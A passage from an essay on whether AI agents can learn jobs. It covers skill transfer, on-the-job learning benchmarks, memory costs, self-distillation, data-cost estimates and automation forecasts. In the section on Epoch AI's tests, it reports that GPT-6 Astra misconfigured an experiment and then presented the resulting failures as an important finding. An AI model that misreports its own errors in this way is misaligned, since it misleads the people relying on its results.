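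In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, discuss Narayanan's claim that the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. He expects agents to learn how to handle unusual cases mainly by doing real tasks in real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want an agent to learn through mistakes that affect them. Cotra asked what would happen if training on games, code and simulations carried over to such tasks. Narayanan agreed that significant transfer, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. But Cotra pointed out that nobody can test how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training data without knowing what that data contains.

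Experiments with open models avoid only part of the problem. Xi and colleagues know exactly which tasks they used for reinforcement learning, but they started from a Qwen model whose earlier training they did not control. If that training included something like WebShop, the apparent transfer from SearchQA may partly come from a skill the model had already learned. Researchers can also write new tasks after a model's release, as they do with unfamiliar games, which rules out exact copies in its training data but not similar tasks.

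Cotra proposed that a small engineering team try to build an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably enough for customers, even if it was far too slow and expensive to sell. The agent could, for example, check every action three times. Success would be an early sign of what cheaper agents might later do. Narayanan said it would be very convincing, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents reliable enough.

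The test measures reliability separately from cost, which ordinary benchmarks rarely do. It also addresses Narayanan's concern that mistakes do much more harm in some tasks than in others. A shopping agent that spends a customer's money on the wrong thing does more damage than a poor research summary that wastes a reader's time. If a slow, careful agent could avoid such mistakes without first making thousands of them in real shops, developers would need less real-world data than Narayanan expects.

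But success at online shopping would no longer be good evidence of transfer, because developers buy copies of websites for models to practice on, and a model may be familiar with online shops before it visits a real one. The engineering team would know what training it had added but not what the developer had already included. For the test to be informative, a developer would have to name an occupation it had left out of its expert data and practice environments, and let outsiders test the model on it.

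Cotra also wanted this information for more than forecasting. She worries that companies could develop a system that learns new tasks from very few examples, using only simulations and their own internal work. The public would have little warning before the system was used for other jobs. She suggested that outsiders should be able to see how much companies rely on AI internally, including the results of their productivity experiments and how much authority they give AI systems. Narayanan strongly supported this. Such records would show when a company had begun to trust its agents with a wide range of work, but without the training data, outsiders could not tell how much of the agents' ability came from transfer.

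## Whether agents can learn a job while doing it

If an agent could learn a job from a few weeks of work, its developer would need little data about that job beforehand. A new bookkeeper learns on the job, by closing the books a few times while somebody checks the work. An agent can keep its experience in the context window and use it until the session ends, or its developer can train the experience into the weights so that it lasts beyond the session.

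### Learning during one long task

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, measured learning within a session in *EdgeBench* (2026). The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each. The professional tasks come from fields such as finance and law, and each would take about three days for someone with at least three years' experience.

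Agents work on a task for at least 12 hours. They can run tests in their own workspace as often as they like. They can also submit their work to a separate judge, which grades it against hidden cases or a private rubric and returns scores or comments. For many of the professional tasks, these comments imitate a client's reviews. Five models made three 12-hour runs on each task, and the whole study covers about 38,000 hours.

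Individual runs were erratic, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, though, each model's progress followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time spent on the task and S(t) is the best score so far, out of 100. S_max is the ceiling the score approaches, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. A larger β means most of the progress happens within a narrower range of times. The curve fitted all five models' scores with an R² of at least 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the run with a typical error of less than one point.

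| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours | Professional tasks only, after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 38.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 37.0 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, a curve with a ceiling of 56, a t_mid of 0.76 hours and a β of 0.88 matches the scores published for every two hours to within 0.3 points. On that curve, the agent gets halfway to its ceiling in 46 minutes, but going from 12 hours to 24 adds only two points, and a 40-hour week would reach about 54. ByteDance cautions that the ceiling describes only the period it measured, since with longer experience an agent might find approaches it cannot reach in a day.

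ByteDance explains the shape by treating a task as many small parts that help to unlock one another. If x is the share of the ceiling an agent has reached, the curve is the solution of

dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress is slow at first because the agent has solved little that it can build on, and it slows again at the end because little is left to solve. The curve uses the logarithm of time because each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. The data barely test this explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

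An agent's best score could also rise through luck, because more attempts give it more chances. To test this, ByteDance compared two ways of giving Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run averaged 43.0 across the tasks, while the best of six fresh two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Carrying experience beyond two hours therefore added 6.9 points. That understates the total benefit of learning, because each fresh run could still learn during its two hours. On 42 tasks, expanding the context window from 200,000 to 1 million tokens also raised the score, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though the agent could keep notes in files with either window size.

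Newer models also learn faster. ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points, and defined learning speed as the number of points gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the leading models, it doubled roughly every three months. Newer models did not always submit more often, but more of their submissions improved the score. Some of the gain may still come from knowledge the models already had but that became useful only after the first attempt. The trend can't continue for long on these tasks, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

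### How far this resembles learning a job

One of ByteDance's case studies shows how much feedback the agents get. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave physicists detected. In 12 hours it submitted 224 versions, about one every three minutes, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were lowering its score. It spent an hour on those estimates and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 with 17 submissions. Its overall score went from 42.8 to 67.0.

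A bookkeeper who closes the books once a month would need almost 19 years to have 224 monthly closes graded. ByteDance says its curve may not describe settings where feedback comes on a fixed cycle, as it does in much office work. Only the agent's best score counted, so its 197 submissions that made little or no difference didn't hurt its result, but a company that files a wrong tax return can't discard it and keep only its best one.

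A more basic difference is that *EdgeBench* measures how much an agent improves one piece of work, while an employee has to get better at the next piece. An agent that spends 12 hours on a single reconciliation may have learned how the company's accounts work, or it may only have fixed that file. To find out which, a researcher could have an agent close the books from January to June, with ordinary review comments, and compare its first attempt at July with that of an agent that starts in July. ByteDance's comparison of benchmarks includes one that uses sequences of tasks, Continual Learning Bench, but it has only six short tasks.

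The results are still good evidence about part of a job. An agent that can turn a reviewer's comments into a better report needs fewer worked examples of that kind of report beforehand. The 19 professional tasks come closest to testing this ability, and the models scored between 37 and 47 out of 100 on them.

### Learning unfamiliar games

A new employee also has to work out how things are done without full instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of this ability using turn-based games the agent has not seen before. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, and the games require no language or specialist knowledge. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so it measures sample efficiency within a session. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

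| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | under 1% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize lists the perfect score from November in its results table, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its announcement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

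The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how memory affects scores. In July, the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves but not its reasoning for them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on those games.

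With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The model wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and planned several moves ahead. In the earlier game experiments, the best reasoning models needed about as many steps as people.

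Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games, since 25 of the games are public and developers can build others like them. The games are also much simpler than a workplace. Each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Still, they show that when a model can explore freely and remember what it found, it can learn a small system from as little experience as a person needs.

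### Why a long memory is expensive

Weeks of work are harder for an agent to remember than a game. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much a model stores per token of context with how much it stores per token of training data. His example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. As the model reads, it stores a set of numbers for every token in each of its 80 layers to refer back to later. This record, the key-value cache, grows by 320 kilobytes per token.

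The weights, by contrast, take up 16 bits for each of the 70 billion parameters, and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The cache therefore holds about 35 million times as much per token. Patel uses this difference to explain why models learn so much more from a few examples in context than from the same examples in training.

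The cost becomes clear when one applies the 320 kilobytes to the earlier estimates of how many tokens a job produces:

| What the model has to remember | Tokens | Size of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Six months of text and actions | 3 million | 1 terabyte |
| A work-year of text and actions | 6 million | 2 terabytes |
| A work-year of video | 2 billion | 655 terabytes |

The model's weights take up only 0.14 terabytes. The cache for a year of one bookkeeper's text and actions would take up 14 times as much, and the developer would have to store a separate cache for each bookkeeper the agent learned from. A standard transformer also has to read the entire cache every time it produces a token.

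The comparison exaggerates how much the model learns in context, because the cache is much larger than the useful information in it. A token of text carries only a few bits that the model could not have predicted, and most of the 320 kilobytes restates those bits in a form convenient for later use. Methods such as sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache, and compaction, which shrinks it, reduce the computing resources needed. For this reason, Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle.

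It is less clear that models can make good use of such a long memory. Amodei told Patel that a model may get worse if its developer trains it on short contexts and then runs it on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't automatically extend to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

An agent could also write notes for its next session, which takes almost no memory. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and pass written advice to the next beginner. The comparison is too pessimistic for an accounting agent, because a new accountant would want a list of the company's policies. Notes work less well for judgement that is hard to put into words. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower when it had to rely on its notes, which suggests that notes leave out useful information even in simple games.

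### Writing experience back into the weights

Patel estimates that developers use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to serve users, and points out that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. Training the model on transcripts of its sessions, the obvious remedy, teaches it to reproduce everything that happened, including its mistakes, when only a few lessons matter.

On-policy self-distillation is a more selective method. The same model serves as both a teacher, which has extra information in its context, and a student, which does not. Suppose an agent has spent a week at a company and learned that the company counts freight charges on its purchases as part of the cost of inventory. The teacher is the model with that week in its context, and the student is the model without it.

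The student first drafts an entry for a new freight invoice on its own. The teacher then goes through the student's draft and, at each token, works out how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Training compares the two probabilities using

r = log(p_teacher / p_student).

If the student gave "inventory" a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.8, r is +2.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the student instead wrote "expense", which it gave 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.05, r is −2.5, and training makes that word less likely. When the two probabilities are equal, r is zero and nothing changes. After enough examples, the student handles freight correctly without the week's record in its context.

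Unlike RLVR, self-distillation needs no grader, and it gives a training signal at every token. It is called on-policy because the student learns from its own attempts, which keeps the changes to the model small. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the teacher's extra information can be a demonstration chosen beforehand or feedback that arrives after the attempt, so a supervisor's correction could be used. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher sees the correct answer to a maths problem.

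Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested the method with expert demonstrations. They first checked whether the teacher was worth learning from, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had to choose the right software command for a request. The model succeeded 42 percent of the time on its own and every time when its context included a demonstration of the same request. The demonstration contained the answer, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but in the 50 cases they read, the model had also reasoned its way to the answer correctly.

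The teacher's predictions differed from the original model's by 0.68 nats (a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.26 for a model that had learned by ordinary imitation. A smaller difference is better because a model that moves far from its starting point tends to lose its other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In the main test of forgetting, one model learned to use software tools, then to answer chemistry questions, then to reason about medical cases. With ordinary imitation, its performance on each skill fell as soon as it started on the next, but with self-distillation it learned all three and kept them, along with unrelated abilities it already had. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended.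 Across both kinds of test, self-distillation produced higher accuracy and much less forgetting than imitation.

These results make it plausible that a model could learn one duty after another without losing the earlier ones, which the small agents in the transfer experiments often failed to do. But the results cover only three skills, while an occupation has roughly 20 tasks, and the experiments used short questions with expert answers. An agent learning on the job would have to supply the teacher's knowledge from its own experience. If it had misunderstood the company's freight policy, self-distillation would train that mistake into its weights as effectively as correct knowledge.

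Patel also points out that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from it. The teacher's feedback on later steps is then of little use, because the teacher would never have reached them. One proposed solution is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards. The problem matters most for long tasks such as the month-end close.

### Practice in simulations the model builds

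Self-distillation can only pass on what the agent learned during the session. Patel suggests that a model could also use computing power between sessions to build practice environments that resemble its user's work and train in them. He calls this dreaming. After a week with a bookkeeper, the model might make a copy of the company's accounts, invent a supplier that sends duplicate invoices, and practise until it catches them. Game-playing systems such as EfficientZero and Dreamer already learn from simulated practice, but Patel calls the idea much more speculative for ordinary work, because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

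Forethought considers dreaming a promising way to use less real data, but practicing on invented tasks costs money. Erdil and colleagues' assumptions imply a cost of $7.50 per attempt, so 64 attempts at each of 100 invented tasks would cost $48,000, more than half a year's wages at $40 an hour. A developer could justify that for a role that thousands of people share, but hardly for one clerk unless attempts became much cheaper. The simulation also has to be accurate, which is much harder to achieve for a client's reactions than for bookkeeping software.

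### Why products that learn from use pool their users

Some products already update their models' weights based on how people use them. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the programming tool Cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept.

Cursor doesn't train a separate model this way for each programmer because one person produces too little feedback. A programmer who sees 1,000 suggestions a day would need 1,600 working years to produce as much feedback as Cursor collects in a day. Pooling feedback works because a good completion for one programmer is usually good for another. Programmers also respond within seconds, and a bad suggestion does almost no harm.

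Little of an accountant's work is like this. Whether a lease is unusual enough to need special treatment depends on the company, and the answer may come only with the audit. Lessons from different companies can also contradict each other. If one company adds freight costs to inventory and another treats them as an expense, training a shared model on both teaches it neither policy reliably. The developer would have to keep such lessons in each company's context or in separate weights, and companies might not let it train on their data at all. Patel says no model has yet learned different things for different users through online training, because a single session contains enough for a person to learn from but not enough to improve a model's weights.

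He expects this to change. In his scenario for late 2027, an agent works alongside someone for a week, and the person gives the result a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the developer distils what the agent learned into the base model, which can then attempt slightly less familiar work the following week. The thumbs-up carries no more information than an accepted edit in Cursor, but the developer only needs it to decide whether the week is worth learning from, because self-distillation supplies the detail. This would let an agent learn from far fewer users than Cursor Tab needs, provided it correctly understood what happened during the week.

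For skills specific to one role, Forethought expects an agent to learn by shadowing the person who has them. A year of that person's text and actions is about 6 million tokens, 30 times as much as the disaster articles that Shenfeld and colleagues used. But before training on the articles, they turned them into a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the originals. An agent learning from a year of someone's work would have to decide for itself what the questions should be.

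## What the data estimates imply for when work is automated

A developer could record one accountant's work for a year quite cheaply. Whether it could afford to do the same for every occupation depends on whether each one takes ten such years, a few hundred, or tens of thousands. The total is

total data = C + n × d,

where C is the training that all occupations share, n is the number of kinds of work, and d is the marginal data for each. If C and d are in work-years, multiplying the total by the price of a work-year gives the cost.

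### Three cases

These three cases all assume 800 kinds of work and a price of $100,000 per work-year.

| Case | C (work-years) | d (work-years) | Total (work-years) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 0 | 50,000 | 40 million | $4 trillion |
| Partial transfer | 0 | 333 | 267,000 | $27 billion |
| Strong transfer | 10,000 | 10 | 18,000 | $1.8 billion |

C is zero in the first two rows for simplicity. Adding 10,000 work-years of shared training would raise the partial-transfer total by only 4 percent.

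All of these inputs are guesses. At Patel's rate for video, 50,000 work-years is 100 trillion tokens, so the no-transfer case assumes every occupation needs as much data as a frontier model. The 333 work-years are what 1,000 people would record in four months. Ten work-years is enough time for 20,000 one-hour practice tasks, or 1,000 for each of the roughly 20 task requirements in an occupation.

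The number of kinds of work is also uncertain. 800 is reasonable if each occupation in O\*NET counts once. If each of its nearly 19,000 task requirements counted separately and d stayed the same, partial transfer would cost about $630 billion, though a single task should need less data than a whole occupation. The price of $100,000 a year could also be too high or too low. Recording people whose employers already pay their wages should cost much less, while experts at the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers would cost $300,000 a year.

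The marginal data d matters most, because it differs by a factor of 5,000 between the first case and the last. The no-transfer case is far more extreme than Patel's view, which is that each skill takes hundreds of experts. If 300 experts spent a month on each of an occupation's 20 task requirements, d would be 500 work-years, and 800 occupations would cost $40 billion, which is much closer to the partial-transfer case. The $4 trillion comes from treating the data behind a whole model as marginal data.

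Strong transfer probably costs more than the table suggests. Barnett and colleagues' 10,000 years of practice equal about 44,000 work-years, which raises the total to 52,000 work-years and the cost to $5.2 billion. If developers commissioned that practice as graded tasks, it would cost about $22 billion, and strong transfer would be only slightly cheaper than partial transfer.

Depue's estimates of data spending help turn these costs into dates. Suppose spending grows at a steady rate from $7 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, then stays there.

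| Case | Cost | When total spending since the start of 2026 reaches it | Time for 1,000 people per occupation to record d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | $4 trillion | late 2060s | 50 years |
| Partial transfer | $27 billion | early 2028 | 4 months |
| Strong transfer | $1.8 billion to $23 billion | 2026 to early 2028 | 4 days |

These are the earliest dates at which developers could have paid for the data. The real dates would be later, because developers spend much of their data budget on software engineering and on improving skills that models already have, leaving only part of it for new occupations. Still, unless d is in the thousands, the cost of data is unlikely to delay automation by decades.

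### What more money cannot speed up

In Forethought's scenario, the whole world cooperates, and for each job 1,000 people record their screens and wear head-mounted video cameras for four months, producing about 300 years of experience. The scenario is set after automated researchers have built a learner at least as efficient as a person, which would hardly need that much data. A model that learns as poorly as current ones might need more.

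Four months of recordings cannot capture a whole year-long project, no matter how many people are recorded. If American tax accountants recorded their work from June to September, they would miss the spring filing season. Companies' old ledgers and emails go back further, but they leave out most of the steps people took to produce them.

Learning from results can take even longer. If an agent needs r rounds of feedback and each round takes L months, it needs at least r × L months. A tax agent that has to try five versions of its approach and wait a year for each audit needs five years. An experienced auditor could review the returns within days, but the agent might learn that auditor's preferences instead of what the tax authority will accept.

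Companies may also refuse to share their records. Many rely on private data to keep competitors away, and a developer that trained a general model on that data could sell the model to those competitors. Forethought says the winning sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data.

Forethought nevertheless expects many companies to agree, for two reasons. First, a model trained on the data would create value across the whole economy, so a developer could offer a company more than its expected future profits, perhaps paying in the developer's own shares. Second, and more convincing to Forethought, the developer could fine-tune a model for that company alone. The company would then keep its advantage while replacing some of its employees with an AI system.

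Exclusive deals would slow learning because the developer could not pool data from different companies. Each company's version of an occupation would become a separate kind of work. If 1,000 companies each employed people in 50 occupations, n would be 50,000. Recording all of them would cost $50 billion if d were 10 work-years and $1.7 trillion if d were 333. Most companies also don't employ enough people in one occupation to record 333 work-years in a reasonable time. Exclusive deals are therefore practical for most companies only if a model needs little data about each company.

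Some companies might turn down even a good offer. Executives may want to keep running their own business, or hold out for a larger share of the gains. They may not trust the developer to honor an exclusive deal, and employees may resist recording their work to train the AI that will replace them. Forethought expects competition to weaken this resistance, since a company would struggle to keep refusing once a rival had adopted AI. A tax authority or a public hospital faces much less competitive pressure.

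### What forecasters assume about transfer

*AI Timelines* records a 2023 debate about when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote. The three forecasters had each spent hundreds of hours on the question. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years (roughly 2027), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave 13 (roughly 2036), and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40 (roughly 2063). They were forecasting when AI could do the jobs, which may be well before employers hand them over.

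Kokotajlo expected developers to need only a little training on long tasks. His example was training on 100 trillion data points to predict the next moment, followed by 100 million or fewer tasks that each last a million seconds. A million seconds is about 280 hours, so 100 million of these tasks would hold 14 million work-years of experience. Paying people $100,000 a year to supply all of it would cost $1.4 trillion. But if models attempted each task 64 times, developers would need only about 220,000 work-years of distinct tasks, which would cost $22 billion. His forecast therefore requires much less data than the no-transfer case, provided developers can build practice tasks that last weeks.

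Neither Cotra nor Erdil expected transfer to improve much within the next few years. Cotra still thought developers could train a model directly to be very good at AI research, even if it transferred skills less well than a person, and that this would speed up everything else. Erdil, however, saw weak transfer as one of the main reasons to doubt that AI would soon speed up the economy or its own development. He also gave only a 50 percent chance that models based mainly on computing power captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would roughly agree with Cotra's date, so part of the gap between 13 years and 40 came from his general caution about such models.

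All three said that much better transfer would shorten their forecasts substantially. They gave the example of an AI trained on one type of video game that could then learn another type very quickly. Within three years, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came close to this, although the games are small and the model may have practised on similar ones.

Cotra had already moved her forecast much earlier by the start of 2025, because agents had improved at tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027 at that point, and her new forecast was about halfway between his and her original one, which would put her median in the early 2030s. She still had doubts, because she had expected agents that could reliably book flights and do the shopping, but none had appeared. In 2026 she wrote that she had underestimated AI capabilities again.

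Erdil also moved his date earlier, though it remained far later than the others'. He founded Mechanize with Barnett and Besiroglu in 2025. That April, he and Besiroglu told Patel that they expected AI able to replace remote workers around 2045 or later. That date fits with the founders' optimism about broad practice if remote jobs require other abilities besides learning new computer tasks quickly.

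Kokotajlo also described a narrower disagreement with Erdil that will be easier to settle. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine learning experiments but does not write code. In 2023 he expected that within four years, AI assistants would probably be able to write and debug most of those experiments while he designed them and interpreted the results. He reported that Erdil did not expect this within 15 years. OpenAI's figures on its own research, discussed below, suggest that Kokotajlo was much closer.

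The forecasts by Patel and Forethought cover other outcomes, so their dates are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Date | What the forecaster expects about learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 | Short tasks supply most of the training |
| Cotra, 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2036 | Direct training on AI research can make up for weak transfer |
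| Erdil, 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2063 | Transfer stays weak and holds back economic effects |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025 | AI can replace remote workers | 2045 or later | Broad practice helps, but other abilities take longer |
| Patel, 2026 | Demand for human software engineers is higher than in 2026 | 2028 | Developers have to teach skills one at a time |
| Forethought, 2026 | AI has learned to automate most work in competitive industries | Within a year of a software intelligence explosion | Automated researchers find an efficient learner first |

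Patel could win the bet even if AI did most of the programming. If AI tripled what each engineer could produce, companies would need more engineers only if they wanted more than three times as much software. Losing the bet would not prove much about transfer either. Developers have trained models more heavily on code than on almost any other kind of work, so the models could reduce demand for programmers without making accounting any easier to automate.

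Forethought's forecast gives no calendar date because it counts from the explosion, which may come late or never happen. If the explosion came in 2030, the forecast would put automation in most competitive industries at about 2031. That one-year gap also depends on companies agreeing to share their data and on the new learner working as well on real jobs as it did inside the data centre.

### How agents do on real work

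Tests on ordinary work help check the earliest of these dates. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to have agents do three of his own tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives his estimates of when an agent would succeed on its first try. For the article task, a first try includes two rounds of staff comments.

| Task | What happened in February | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
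|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | The site worked, but its predictions were often wrong and features were missing | 10% | late 2027 |
| Analyse data and write an article | So many small errors remained that Ho preferred to start again | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | The agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes | 10% | mid-2028 |

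The copying job is mostly tedious and takes Ho about two hours. He notes that METR's time horizons for operating software visually are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures but grow at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap is 6.6, so computer use would be about three years behind coding. At that rate, an agent with a three-minute horizon in February 2026 would reach two hours in the autumn of 2028, a few months after Ho's date.

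Ho expects to move to other tasks as agents take over the ones they can do, so he did not conclude that he would lose his job in 2029. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If a model became better at this, the hard part would be following the conversation and asking good questions on the spot. People often notice such tasks only after AI has taken over the easier ones, so forecasts that treat a job as a fixed list of tasks will tend to predict automation too early.

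Epoch AI repeated the exercise more systematically in October. It gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded their work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

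Models that score 65 percent may have met mainly the easier requirements, so the score does not show that two-thirds of the work is ready to automate. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. Someone therefore still has to check and repair such work, which raises the running cost in the break-even condition.

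The results fit the distinction between work that is easy to practise and work that isn't. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. A new employee also has to learn a house style from examples, and the chart suggests that a model can have enough data in its context and still fail to learn it. Making a basic chart was a simpler task. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one in one try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and has partly automated it.

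Epoch AI tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and its work involves more writing and judgement than many office jobs, so a bookkeeping firm might get better results on reconciliations. But if the leading models still fall short at an organisation that studies AI and knows how to use it, Kokotajlo's original date of 2027 for automating 99 percent of remote jobs looks early.

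AI agents look more capable on standard benchmarks. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, shortly after OpenAI released the test. Epoch AI attributes the gap between such scores and AI's limited economic effects to how people build benchmarks. Tasks have to be clean and self-contained so that researchers can grade them quickly, whereas an accountant often has to work out what the client is asking for and which records are missing.

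### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's researchers are in a better position to use agents than most employees, because their employer builds the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents complete research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
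|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One rough way to extend the trend is to assume that the odds of success (the number of successes for each failure) keep growing at the same rate. In seven months, the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 (2.9-fold) for the shorter tasks and from 0.15 to 0.54 (3.6-fold) for the longer ones. At these rates, agents would complete 90 percent of both kinds of task by early 2028 and 99 percent by about the middle of 2029.

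Two measurements are not enough to establish a trend, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents. Agents improved faster than the figures suggest if researchers handed over harder work in October, and more slowly if researchers had learned to choose tasks that agents do well. The estimates also cover only tasks that somebody chose to delegate, so an agent that completed 99 percent of them could still be unable to do the rest of a researcher's job.

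Success also varied by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The lower figure is surprising if success depends mostly on the amount of training data, because code is abundant. But much of the serving code probably depends on OpenAI's private systems, which public code would not cover. Writing it may also be harder than monitoring training runs, so the difference in success rates does not by itself show how much more data the agents would need.

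Agents often need human help to succeed. In the six months before OpenAI's earlier report on its research agents, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more computing power by then, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

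Researchers still value the agents. EconoTimes reports that in a survey posing a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the leading coding agents. Median use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. An accountant paid $40 an hour costs $320 a day, so an accounting firm could not justify that much use per employee unless agents multiplied what each accountant produced.

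For most other occupations, no comparable measurements exist. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 29 public benchmarks for agents that models have not yet largely solved. Together they cover 924 of the 18,797 tasks in O\*NET, and only 208 of the 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 21 of 51 in office and administrative work and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. A developer could collect the data to automate an occupation the benchmarks don't cover without any change in the public benchmark scores.
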